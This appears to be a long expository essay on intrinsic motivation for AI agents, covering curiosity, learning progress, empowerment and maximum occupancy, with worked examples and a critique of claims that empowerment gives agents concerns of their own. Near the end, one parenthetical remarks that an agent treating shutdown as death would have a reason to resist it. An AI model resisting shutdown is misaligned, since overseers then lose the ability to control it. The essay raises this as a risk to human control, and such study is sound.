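A person picked the needs that the simulated foragers and the simulated bacterium pursued, and set the level of each that counted as good. Some researchers look for motivations that don't refer to any particular need or task. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) calls such motivations "good candidates for the role of value functions" in embodied agents, using "value functions" loosely to mean standards of evaluation. Two of the main candidates are curiosity, which rewards an agent for what it learns, and empowerment, which rates a situation by how much the agent could do from it.

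### What makes a motivation intrinsic

Psychologists usually say that people are intrinsically motivated when they do something, such as a crossword, for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn that this definition can become circular, and it gives a roboticist nothing to calculate. They instead adopt a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, under which a situation is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information with one another, "independently of their semantics". The agent might compare what it expected with what it senses, or the readings of two sensors at the same moment, but what the sensors measure must make no difference.

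A robot that seeks surprises meets this criterion, while a robot that seeks food to keep its energy level stable does not. If someone swapped the wires of the robot's fuel gauge and microphone, the surprise-seeking robot would carry on as before, because it responds to how unexpected a reading is, whatever the reading measures. The food-seeking robot would start trying to keep the noise level up.

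A motivation can come from inside an agent and still be extrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan compare three children doing their homework: one to avoid punishment by the parents, one in the hope of getting a dream job later, and one because the problems are enjoyable. The hope of a job comes from inside the child, but it is extrinsic because the homework is only a means. By the same criterion, Keramati and Gutkin's need-based reward is internal and extrinsic, since its formula depends on knowing which variable is energy. A 2023 survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction, stating that extrinsic motivation assumes an expert or a need that supervises learning.

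A motivation can meet the criterion without being useful. Oudeyer and Kaplan list a motivation for familiarity, for example, which gives a robot more reward the better it predicts its surroundings, so the robot could satisfy it by staring at a blank wall.

### Curiosity and the problem of noise

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, want robots to be curious because a robot that learned throughout its life would eventually need thousands of skills, and writing a reward function for each would be impractical. Children learn without such reward functions, and often prefer keys and magazines to the toys that adults choose for them.

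The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards a robot for its prediction errors. The robot predicts what it will sense next, and the reward is the difference between the prediction and what happens. This works well where the robot can eventually learn to predict everything. In a real room, the robot keeps seeking out whatever it can never predict. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that might learn to run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would require perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the error stays high and the robot keeps crashing.

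The repair is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which the errors shrink:

$$r_t = \langle E \rangle_{\text{earlier}} - \langle E \rangle_{\text{recent}}$$

Here $\langle E \rangle$ is the average prediction error over multiple attempts. The table compares the two rewards for a robot with three things to do.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
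|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running into a wall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Staring at a white wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot watched a leaf in the wind and then turned to a white wall, its prediction error would drop sharply although it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot group similar situations and measure progress within each group. They tested this system in a physical robot on a baby's play mat, among objects it could learn to handle. The robot first spent its time on whatever was easy to learn, then moved on to harder things, and it avoided situations where there was nothing to learn.

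Once a robot driven by this kind of curiosity can predict the ball, its prediction errors stop falling and the ball gives it no more reward. This works well for exploration, but a robot that has learned to predict everything in its home has no reason to prefer the middle of the kitchen to the gap behind the refrigerator. The reason, according to Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, is that such motivations rate the path an agent has already taken, by comparing new information with old. A *future-directed motivation* rates a state by what the agent could do from it, so it still distinguishes the kitchen from the gap when there is nothing left to learn.

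### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. It measures how much influence an agent could have on what it will later sense. The idea comes from the theory of communication, which asks how much information a telephone line or a radio link can carry. Here the world itself is the link. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by sensing the result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that could get through:

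$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the agent's present state, $A$ is its action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what it senses afterwards. The maximum runs over every way of choosing among the actions, each described by probabilities $p(a)$. The *mutual information* $I$ is a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

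The *entropy* $H$ measures uncertainty. For example, four equally likely results have an entropy of 2 bits. The first term is large when the agent can bring about many different results. The second is large when the result remains uncertain after the agent has chosen its action. For high empowerment, an agent therefore needs a variety of possible results and reliable control over which one it gets.

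If every action has only one possible result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and senses only its position. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Where the robot is | Results after one move | Empowerment | Results after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
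| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the four moves run into walls and have the same result. (A cell beside one wall still scores 2 bits for one move, because staying put counts as a fourth result.)

Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If the open floor is slippery, so that each move works 80% of the time and otherwise takes the robot to one of the other three neighbouring cells at random, empowerment for one move falls from 2 bits to 0.96. If the floor carries the robot in a random direction whatever it does, empowerment is zero. A robot that seeks empowerment would therefore avoid the bouncing wall that attracts an error-seeking robot. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that hasn't explored a place may mistake its own ignorance for noise and stay away, although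 a visit would have shown it how to control what happens there.

Empowerment depends on the body as well as the room. A robot that could also jump could reach more outcomes from the same corner. In a simulated world of blocks, Salge and colleagues gave agents different bodies and let them rearrange their surroundings to raise their empowerment. All the agents used the same formula, but they built recognisably different structures that suited their bodies' abilities. Salge and colleagues hope that such a motivation would keep working after an agent lost a leg or an eye, as an animal's does, without anyone retuning it.

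Empowerment can also replace expected free energy in an active inference agent. Biehl and colleagues separated the part of such an agent that predicts the consequences of actions from the part that rates them, and showed that the predictive part also works with other ratings. A robot choosing between a familiar and an unfamiliar charging dock could use the same predictions to estimate which dock would leave it with more control.

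### What an agent could do and what it does

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its future. Researchers call this *potential empowerment* to distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, the information that a particular way of acting actually carries into the future. On the open floor, potential empowerment for one move is 2 bits. A robot that chooses evenly between left and right has an effective empowerment of 1 bit there, and one that always goes left has 0 bits because its action never varies.

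An agent that seeks potential empowerment goes to places where it could do many things, though it may then do none of them. It only has to predict the results of its actions, which requires a model of how they change its later sensor readings.

Empowerment is easy to calculate on a small grid but impractical to calculate in most other environments, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. With 17 possible actions, there are about two trillion sequences of ten steps. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for calculating the capacity of a noisy channel exactly, has to consider all of them.

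Salge and colleagues instead tried a random sample of action sequences and counted the different results, which works in a world without noise. The estimate is good if random behaviour reaches all the results about equally often. With ten equally likely results, 50 samples will usually find every one. If one result has a 91% chance and the other nine have 1% each, 50 samples find only four or five of the ten on average, and the estimate falls from 3.3 bits to about 2.2. Valuable options are often rare in this way, such as opening a door with a key, which random movements seldom achieve.

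Fixed action sequences also describe a skilled agent's abilities poorly. A person carrying a full cup across a room adjusts their movements along the way instead of planning them all in advance. For an agent that reacts as it goes, a better measure is the number of different outcomes it knows how to bring about from its current state.

### Skills that estimate empowerment

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, turned that question into a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment. It trains two policies together, one that gets the agent into a promising state and one that tries things out from there:

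1. The *potential policy* controls the agent for the first 100 steps of a run and stops in some state $s_0$.
2. The system draws a skill $z$ at random. A skill is a list of numbers that the *skill policy* receives as an extra input, so that different lists lead to different behaviour. The skill policy follows the same skill for the rest of the run.
3. A classifier receives $s_0$ and a later state, and estimates which skill the agent was following.
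4. The skill policy earns a higher reward when the classifier can identify the skill. Over time, the skills come to have clearly different results.
5. The system averages the expected reward over eight random skills. The average is the score of the state from which they start.
6. The potential policy uses these scores as its own reward, and learns to reach high-scoring states and remain in them.

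The classifier's success puts a lower limit on empowerment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}\right] \;\le\; I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the skill, $s_+$ is the later state, and $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right skill. Suppose there are four skills, each drawn with probability 0.25. If the classifier always gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the left side is $\log_2(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.85 bits. If the agent is walled in, every skill has the same result, so the classifier can do no better than 0.25 and the left side is 0.

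The score can be too low if the classifier misses real differences between the results or if the agent hasn't learned the best skills for that state. In theory it can't be too high, but the proof assumes exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

Practising from wherever the potential policy stops was essential. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the usual starting point instead, the agent still learned sensible skills there, but the potential policy no longer reliably reached good states, because it had no dependable scores for places where the agent had never tried its skills.

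### What the empowered agents did

The hardest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The agent sees only part of its world, as a list of 1,345 numbers, and has 17 actions, including ones for gathering, crafting, fighting, eating and drinking. The game lists 22 achievements, which the researchers used to judge the agent but never to reward it. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per run. The best earlier method based on intrinsic exploration had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training.

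The comparison slightly favors the new method because the official step count excludes extra trials used to train the classifier. In these trials, the system copied the states where the potential policy stopped and tried extra skills from the copies. This added 0.9 simulated steps for each step in the official count.

The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, used it to make tools, and dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also learned to surround itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which Ji and colleagues call building a house. They found examples of building in all five training runs, but selected the examples and don't report how often the agent did it.

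Empowerment needs no separate term for survival, because a dead agent can't influence anything. For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result makes sense, because an agent with an axe and a table gets the same reward as one with empty hands if both live equally long. Empowerment also ranks the states in which the agent is alive, so it avoids the difficulty that Potapov and colleagues found with survival as a goal.

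Another test by Ji and colleagues makes it less clear how much empowerment contributes to the agent's success. The skill policy's reward initially leaves out a correction that the lower limit requires, because the correction discourages exploration, and the system phases it in later. When they left the correction out permanently, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its scores no longer estimated empowerment. When they included it from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer. Learning a wide range of distinguishable skills evidently helps in this game, but measuring empowerment correctly can hinder the agent.

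The other tasks took place in simulated physical worlds, where the agent controlled a four-legged "ant" or a gripper.

| Task | Variables that counted toward empowerment | Where the potential policy went | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball in a closed arena | All 42, including joints and positions | To the middle of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| The same ant and ball | The position of the ball | To the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
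| Gripper and three blocks | The positions of the blocks | Behind the blocks | Knocked them in different directions |

In each case, the potential policy moved to a good position and stayed there, and the skills then made use of that position. Two older methods did much worse with the same variables. Both mostly stood still in the first task, and in the second, one sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant has little control over it.

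### Who decides which variables count

The two ant tasks use the same body, arena and formula. The ant headed for the middle of the arena in one and the ball in the other because Ji and colleagues had changed which variables counted. This choice acted as a reward function, although a less specific one. It specified that the ant should be able to move the ball, but not where the ball should go.

The Craftax-Classic experiments measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because empowerment over health includes being able to lower it as well as raise it, so an agent that could make itself ill would score higher than one that could not. Leaving them out is sensible, but it depends on knowing that low health is bad, which is not part of the formula. The choice also suits the game's achievements. Many of them involve collecting or making things,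 so an agent rewarded for controlling its inventory should do well at them.

This is consistent with Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, which allows a motivation to use only some of a robot's sensors, provided that the calculation doesn't depend on what the readings mean. The calculation in Craftax-Classic satisfies this condition, but the researchers considered the meaning of the readings when they chose them, so the motivation still reflects their judgement of what matters.

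If a robot counts everything it senses to avoid this choice, its empowerment has no natural limit in a continuous world. Suppose a gripper can stop anywhere along a one-metre rail. If the robot distinguishes positions a centimetre apart, it has 100 to choose from, which is 6.6 bits. If it distinguishes positions a thousandth of a millimetre apart, it has a million, or 19.9 bits. With perfect precision, the number of positions is infinite. Researchers prevent this by adding noise to the readings, which hides small differences, so the amount of noise determines how large a change must be to count.

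Without enough restraint, the agent can score highly while doing almost nothing. In the version of the ant task with all 42 variables, one variant of the method learned skills that differed only by tiny movements, and its classifier learned to tell them apart. When Ji and colleagues tried a more flexible classifier in the ball task, the resulting skills moved the ball into 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard method, and barely moved it within a run. The researchers therefore don't trust the information score alone. They also measure the distance to the middle of the arena, to the ball or to the blocks, and these measures rely on a person's idea of meaningful behaviour.

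The choice of variables also affects how groups behave. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents, each seeking its own empowerment. The flock split into two bands that travelled in opposite directions. In other researchers' earlier work, agents that tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach had formed a single flock that moved in one direction. Shah and colleagues note that what the agents sense about their possible futures affects their behaviour, though the two studies also calculated the agents' options differently. When Shah and colleagues joined two agents by a tendon, the pair cooperated if they were about equally strong, but a stronger agent dominated a weaker one. This is an early sign of how empowerment might affect relations between machines and people.

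### Whether having options helps with later tasks

Salge and colleagues proposed elsewhere that empowerment would prepare an agent for a wide range of goals it doesn't yet have. Similarly, a person who expects instructions but doesn't know which should wait near the door with the keys in hand. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) set out to prove when empowerment prepares an agent this way.

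They first showed that states with high potential empowerment are central in a precise sense. Suppose an observer knows where a robot is but not what it will do, and has to forecast its future. The observer chooses the forecast that does least badly in the worst case. The error in that worst case equals the robot's potential empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

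The set $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains every future the robot can bring about from $s_0$, each described by the probabilities of where the robot will be. The observer's forecast is $q$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far a forecast is from the truth. On the open floor of the grid, the best forecast gives each of the four neighbouring cells a probability of one quarter, and the error is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, wherever the robot goes. In the corner, the best forecast gives three cells a probability of one third each, and the error is 1.58 bits.

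The centre in this sense can be somewhere other than the middle of the room. Ji and colleagues tested an agent in a grid where a key at the top of a hallway opened areas that were otherwise closed. The agent started at the bottom, fetched the key and carried it to the middle of the space it could now enter. In another grid, a wall with a narrow door divided the space in two. When the agent looked only a short way ahead, the door and the middle of each half all scored highly. When it looked further ahead, the door scored highest, since an agent in a doorway can quickly reach either side.

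Centrality helps with unknown tasks under certain conditions. Suppose the world has a finite number of separate states, rewards are drawn at random without favouring any state, and the agent uses whichever of its skills earns the most. Ji and colleagues proved that the agent's average reward is then at least about half the information its skills carry, on a suitable scale. This partly confirms the proposal, because more information raises the guaranteed minimum.

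A better minimum does not always lead to a better result. Suppose that from one starting point, an agent can choose between two destinations and always reach the one it chooses. From another, it can choose among three, but it reaches its choice only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up at one of the other two. Each destination's reward is drawn at random from a standard bell curve with a mean of zero.

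| Starting point | Empowerment | Average reward when the agent picks the best destination |
|---|---|---|
| Two destinations, always reached | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three destinations, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

An agent seeking empowerment would choose the first starting point and do slightly worse. Ji and colleagues give a similar example. Information measures how well the agent's possible futures can be told apart, while the reward depends on how much they differ in value.

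Ji and colleagues proved that in continuous worlds, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for any task in which small changes make only a small difference. The gripper that can stop at a million positions within a metre has nearly 20 bits of empowerment. If all those positions were within a millimetre, it would have the same empowerment but couldn't reach the cup beside it.

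The guarantee also fails if some states are more likely to bring rewards than others, as they are in any home. Suppose a household robot can go to a panel of five light switches or to a hallway with doors to eight rooms. The panel's 32 possible settings give the robot 5 bits of empowerment, and the hallway's eight rooms give it 3. If the robot has time to set all the switches and its sensors register them, it maximizes its empowerment by staying at the panel, even though nearly everything its owner might want is in the rooms. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) notes more generally that an agent can remain in a fairly small area as long as there are many states to switch between.

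A curious robot would eventually leave the switches, because it would stop making progress once it could predict the lights. The reward from empowerment doesn't run out when the lights become predictable. Belikov suggests combining motivations that have different weaknesses, and putting agents in worlds with limited energy, where no agent can play with the same toy forever. He proposes experiments to test this. Limited energy would make a robot leave the panel when its battery ran low, but it might go straight back after charging.

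### Using options instead of keeping them

The ant that waits in the middle of the arena could go anywhere and goes nowhere until the other policy takes over. The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards an agent for using its options. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. They hold that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means of keeping this going. The value of a state is

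$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The first entropy is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when the results of an action are unpredictable. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts.

This rule gives an agent a reason to avoid cliffs, though one that followed it carelessly would soon walk off one. After death, the agent has no choices and its state never changes, so every later step adds zero. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among four moves, which adds 2 bits per step, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a discount factor of 0.9. Its discounted total is 20 bits if it lives forever, but about 13 if it dies after ten steps. Near a cliff, the agent therefore does better to vary its moves less for a few steps so that it survives to make more choices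 later.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulations. In a set of connected rooms with food, the occupancy agent ate when it needed to and otherwise roamed widely, while an agent rewarded only for staying alive used much less of the space. A simulated mouse learned to lure a cat away and slip around an obstacle to its food, varying which side it took. On a cart with a pole hinged to the top, an agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly still, while the occupancy agent swung it through a wide range of angles without letting it fall, which the researchers call dancing. As in Craftax-Classic, rewarding survival alone produced narrower behaviour. Agents driven by empowerment or expected free energy also varied their behaviour less than the occupancy agent did.

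The two principles treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains after an action, and maximum occupancy adds it when $\beta$ is above zero. The difference shows in a single step on the grid, if the occupancy agent chooses evenly among its four moves:

| Where the agent is | Empowerment | Occupancy with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Occupancy with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ |
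|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, reliable moves | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Floor that carries it in a random direction | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With $\beta$ at 1, the agent prefers the floor that it can't control, much as an error-seeking robot prefers the bouncing wall. With $\beta$ at 0, it scores as well pushing against four walls as it does in the open, because the formula measures how varied its actions are, whether or not they have any effect. The programmer can fix this by removing moves that have no effect, but then has to decide which moves count, just as Ji and colleagues had to decide which variables counted.

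The programmer also decides what counts as death. In the cart simulation, a run ends when the pole tips too far, although a fallen pole does the cart no harm. A laundry robot that followed the principle would keep its battery charged, because a flat battery would stop it from moving. It would also fold each shirt in as many different ways as it could, not just the way its owner wanted.

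## Whether empowerment gives an agent concerns of its own

In 2016, Guckelsberger and Salge proposed empowerment as the truly intrinsic standard of evaluation that Froese and Ziemke had found missing from embodied AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A precarious agent has to keep obtaining energy and materials, so it must be able to affect its surroundings and sense the result. Empowerment measures this ability.
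2. An agent with zero empowerment can do nothing to recover, so zero marks its viability boundary.
3. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero stays organised, and staying organised keeps its empowerment above zero. By maintaining empowerment, it preserves its capacity to maintain empowerment.
4. An agent that maximises empowerment can tell better situations from worse ones before any of them is fatal.
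5. So if the agent's existence is precarious, the relevance it gives to features of its world is its own.

Guckelsberger and Salge call the loop in the third step *second-order homeostasis*, because the agent regulates its own ability to regulate. They compare it to the self-production of a living cell, which Maturana and Varela described as a system that keeps its own organisation constant. They argue that the loop counts as constitutive autonomy and the ranking of situations as adaptivity, the two things Froese and Ziemke require. They don't defend those requirements, so their conclusion holds only if Froese and Ziemke are right about what an agent needs to have concerns of its own.

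One argument for preferring empowerment to a particular need, such as energy, is that a robot can have a full battery while switched off. Its energy reading is then excellent, but its empowerment is zero because it can do nothing.

### The windy bridge

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity assumes that a living thing can get into difficulty without dying at once. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that an artificial agent may have no such state between functioning and failure. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. The agent is unharmed until it falls, so its condition is the same at the edge as in the middle. The edge is still a worse place to be, because a gust there is more likely to end the agent's ability to act.

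Empowerment captures this, as a simple example shows. Suppose the agent always has four safe moves with four different results, unless a gust blows it off the bridge first. The chance of that is 1% per step in the middle and 20% at the edge. Empowerment for one move is then the chance of staying on the bridge times $\log_2 4$, which gives 1.98 bits in the middle, 1.6 bits at the edge and 0 after a fall.

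The agent can therefore rank its positions even though it has only two conditions, safe and fallen. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense is extremely useful for sense-making but not strictly necessary. They also think that empowerment deals with Wheeler's intra-context problem, because the agent can use it to tell what matters in its present setting. The wind and the edge matter because they affect what the agent will be able to do, while the colour of the railing has no such effect. To work this out, the agent has to predict what its actions would do in places it hasn't reached yet.

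They attribute the result to empowerment being *future-directed*, and contrast empowerment with the "value function" of embodied AI, which an agent uses to judge whether an action was good or bad.

### Looking ahead with an ordinary reward

The contrast is fair if "value function" means a signal that rates an outcome after the event, as in the value systems of the 1990s. It fails for the value function of reinforcement learning, which also looks ahead. Give the agent on the bridge a reward of 1 for each step that leaves it on the bridge and 0 once it has fallen, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that it stays in the middle when it is there, and moves to the middle from the edge if no gust blows it off. The values are

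$$V_{\text{middle}} = 0.99\,(1 + 0.9\,V_{\text{middle}}) \approx 9.1$$

$$V_{\text{edge}} = 0.8\,(1 + 0.9\,V_{\text{middle}}) \approx 7.3$$

| Position | Chance of falling per step | Reward for being there | Value | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1% | 1 | 9.1 | 1.98 bits |
| Edge | 20% | 1 | 7.3 | 1.6 bits |
| Fallen | – | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The reward is the same at the edge of the bridge as in the middle, but the value function differs, for the same reason that empowerment does. The value function, however, depends on a designer's decision that staying on the bridge earns 1. If it earned −1 instead, the agent would do best to jump. The formula for empowerment has no term for bridges or falling, and a fall scores zero because a fallen agent has no choices left.

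This is an advantage, but the formula only measures an agent's options and doesn't make the agent want them. A programmer could just as easily tell the agent to minimise its empowerment, in which case it would walk off the bridge.

Researchers often use empowerment as a reward and derive an ordinary value function from it. In his 2020 thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, Guckelsberger himself describes empowerment as an "information-theoretic intrinsic reward". Biehl and colleagues show how a motivation of this kind yields an action-value function, which rates each action by its expected consequences. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) notes that researchers who formalize a related family of motivations tend to assume that a reward function can define every goal.

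If the agent on the bridge receives its empowerment as a reward after every step, the middle is worth about 18.0 and the edge about 14.5. These are the earlier values multiplied by 1.98, so the agent would behave as it did when rewarded for survival. Empowerment makes a difference only where some living agents have more options than others, as in Craftax-Classic.

A value function also adds up what happens along the way, while empowerment over several steps usually counts only the results at the end. According to *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of such theories, mutual information doesn't add up from step to step, so empowerment has no simple counterpart to the Bellman relation. On an open grid, for example, one move gives 2 bits and two moves give 3.17, not 4. Counting only the end results can lead to odd behavior when those results are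 bad.

### Three agents and one food supply

Guckelsberger and Salge support their claim about survival with an earlier simulation from Guckelsberger and Polani's *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (2014). Three agents took turns at a shared store of food, which held at most 12 units. On its turn, an agent could eat 2 units or do nothing. All three started in need of food.

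| The agent's condition | After eating | After doing nothing or finding too little food |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | In need |
| In need | Satisfied | Dead |
| Dead | Dead | Dead |

An agent could therefore live on one meal every two turns. It sensed its own condition and the level of the store, but not the other agents, so it needed an assumption about how much they would eat. Guckelsberger and Polani tried two: that the others were greedy and ate on every turn, or that they were thrifty and ate about half the time. The agent slowly adjusted the assumption when its predictions failed. It chose the action $a$ with the highest expected empowerment:

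$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\mathcal{E}_h(s')$$

Here $s'$ is a possible next state, and $\mathcal{E}_h(s')$ is the agent's empowerment in that state when it looks $h$ turns ahead. Guckelsberger and Polani compared survival rates in 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each, with different amounts of food and different horizons.

The agents received no reward for eating or staying alive, but they often behaved sensibly. When food was slightly scarce, agents that expected thrifty companions ate while the store was well stocked and saved when it ran low. In a harsher test, the store began with 12 units of food and never refilled. Agents that expected thrifty companions all survived the first four rounds, even when they looked only one turn ahead. Over all eight rounds, what agents assumed about their companions made little difference, since 12 units couldn't feed everyone for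 that long.

Two other findings count against treating empowerment as a measure of viability. When there was enough for everyone and the agents expected the others to be greedy, an agent's empowerment fell as the store filled. A full store can't grow, so the agent's choices led to fewer different levels of food. Agents that looked more than one turn ahead therefore preferred a less full store. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an agent that underestimated the others' appetite might find nothing left.

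The second finding is that agents that looked far ahead in a severe shortage became indecisive and sometimes, in the researchers' word, "suicidal". When there were 12 units of food, no more was coming and the agent expected its companions to be greedy, its empowerment over six turns was zero in every state, even when it was satisfied and had a full store in front of it. It expected the same end whatever it did, so it had no reason to prefer one action to another.

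The same would happen on a bridge certain to collapse in ten steps. If the agent looked twelve steps ahead, the middle and the edge would both score zero, and it would have no reason to step back from the edge. A value function that rewarded each step on the bridge, or one that added up empowerment over short horizons, would still favour the middle, but the agents in the simulation used a single score. Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent can survive, which requires someone to know roughly how long that is.

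Guckelsberger and Salge, citing the study, mention that agents survived under scarcity but not that some gave up. They also say that empowerment makes it unnecessary to define a death state, which is half right. The designers didn't have to mark death as bad, but they did write a dead state into the simulation and decide what led to it.

### Zero empowerment and death

The satisfied agent in front of a full store had zero empowerment but was alive, so zero empowerment can't by itself mark the viability boundary. An agent's empowerment depends on how far it looks ahead and on what it expects others to do. With a short horizon, empowerment can be high even when the agent is doomed. A robot in a falling lift can still wave its arms and see them move, so its empowerment over the next second is high, although nothing it does will save it.

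Guckelsberger and Salge count a switched-off robot as dead, in the sense that it can't regain control by itself. They distinguish this from "information-theoretic death", a complete loss of organisation that no outside help can reverse. If a system consists of many active processes that depend on one another, stopping some of them stops the rest, and the temporary kind of death soon becomes permanent. They concede that most current robots aren't like this, because they don't need constant repair, but reply that a robot will still fall apart eventually if nobody turns it back on.

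But so will any other object, and Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines still applies. A cell decays because its activity has stopped, while a robot in a cupboard probably lasts longer than one that works all day.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and Damasio's framework for mortal agents offers a possible defence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a revised version of the paper, calls terminality "agent-relative". Outsiders may be able to restore parts of the system, but from the agent's perspective, its capacity to act and recover has fallen to zero.

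Consider a laundry robot whose owner switches it off every night and on again every morning. It can do nothing at night, but where it parks in the evening affects what it sees the next day. It would be strange to say that the robot dies daily. Christov-Moore and colleagues needn't say so, since they exclude states from which an external reset brings the agent back. Zero empowerment is then not enough for death, because it also matters whether anyone will come in the morning. (If an agent did treat shutdown as death, it would have a reason to resist it, which is a problem for human control.)

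### Preserving an ability without producing a body

Guckelsberger and Salge state that maximising empowerment can only help to maintain a precarious existence that is already there, not create one. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown how an agent would form itself into a distinct unit, as Maturana and Varela required, and that they assume a boundary between the agent and the world. In their defence, they cite Froese and Ziemke's remark that nobody has a way to test for such a unit outside living and chemical systems.

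These admissions weaken the comparison with a cell. The laundry robot already has a loop of the kind they describe, because each trip to its charger preserves its ability to make the next one. But the trips don't replace a worn gear. The robot maintains an ability, which a machine can do even if every part of it came from a factory. Froese and Ziemke had in mind a system that produces its own parts, as Bourgine and Stewart's hollow sphere does.

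Empowerment also doesn't show which system has something at stake, because an engineer can calculate it for the robot, for the robot's left arm, or for the robot and the washing machine together. This flexibility is still useful if the robot loses an arm.

Christov-Moore and colleagues regard the lack of a fixed boundary between an agent and the world as an opportunity. Without one, an agent may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself, and so protect the partner's options along with its own. This might explain how concern could spread from one agent to another, but not how the first agent came to have any.

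### Why an agent should want options

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, suggest finding out whose goals a machine has by repeatedly asking it why. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, and find no goal of its own in the answers. It painted a portrait in a certain way because it had read a newspaper article that set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative.

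The three researchers think that such questions can properly end only with the system's need to keep itself existing, so they doubt that curiosity is enough. Their example is Curious Whispers, a group of simple robots that look for tunes which are neither too familiar nor too new. It is unclear how finding such a tune helps a robot survive.

The same questions apply to the empowerment-maximising robot that stepped back from the edge of the bridge to keep its options open. It may have done so because a programmer told it to maximise its options, or because it needs them to keep itself going. For an ordinary robot, only the programmer's instruction explains the behaviour, because the robot would continue to exist without those options. A robot with a precarious body would need them. Its calculation would help to preserve the body that carries it out, as hunger does in an animal, and the fact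 that a person wrote the program would no longer be a reason to deny that the robot has concerns of its own.

This is the best case for Guckelsberger and Salge, but it depends mostly on the robot's precarious body. Well-chosen drives to recharge, cool down and repair itself would also help such a robot survive, and they would be its own for the same reason. With empowerment, nobody has to list the robot's needs in advance. If the wheels jammed, the robot's empowerment would drop, but a robot that monitored only its battery would not detect the problem.

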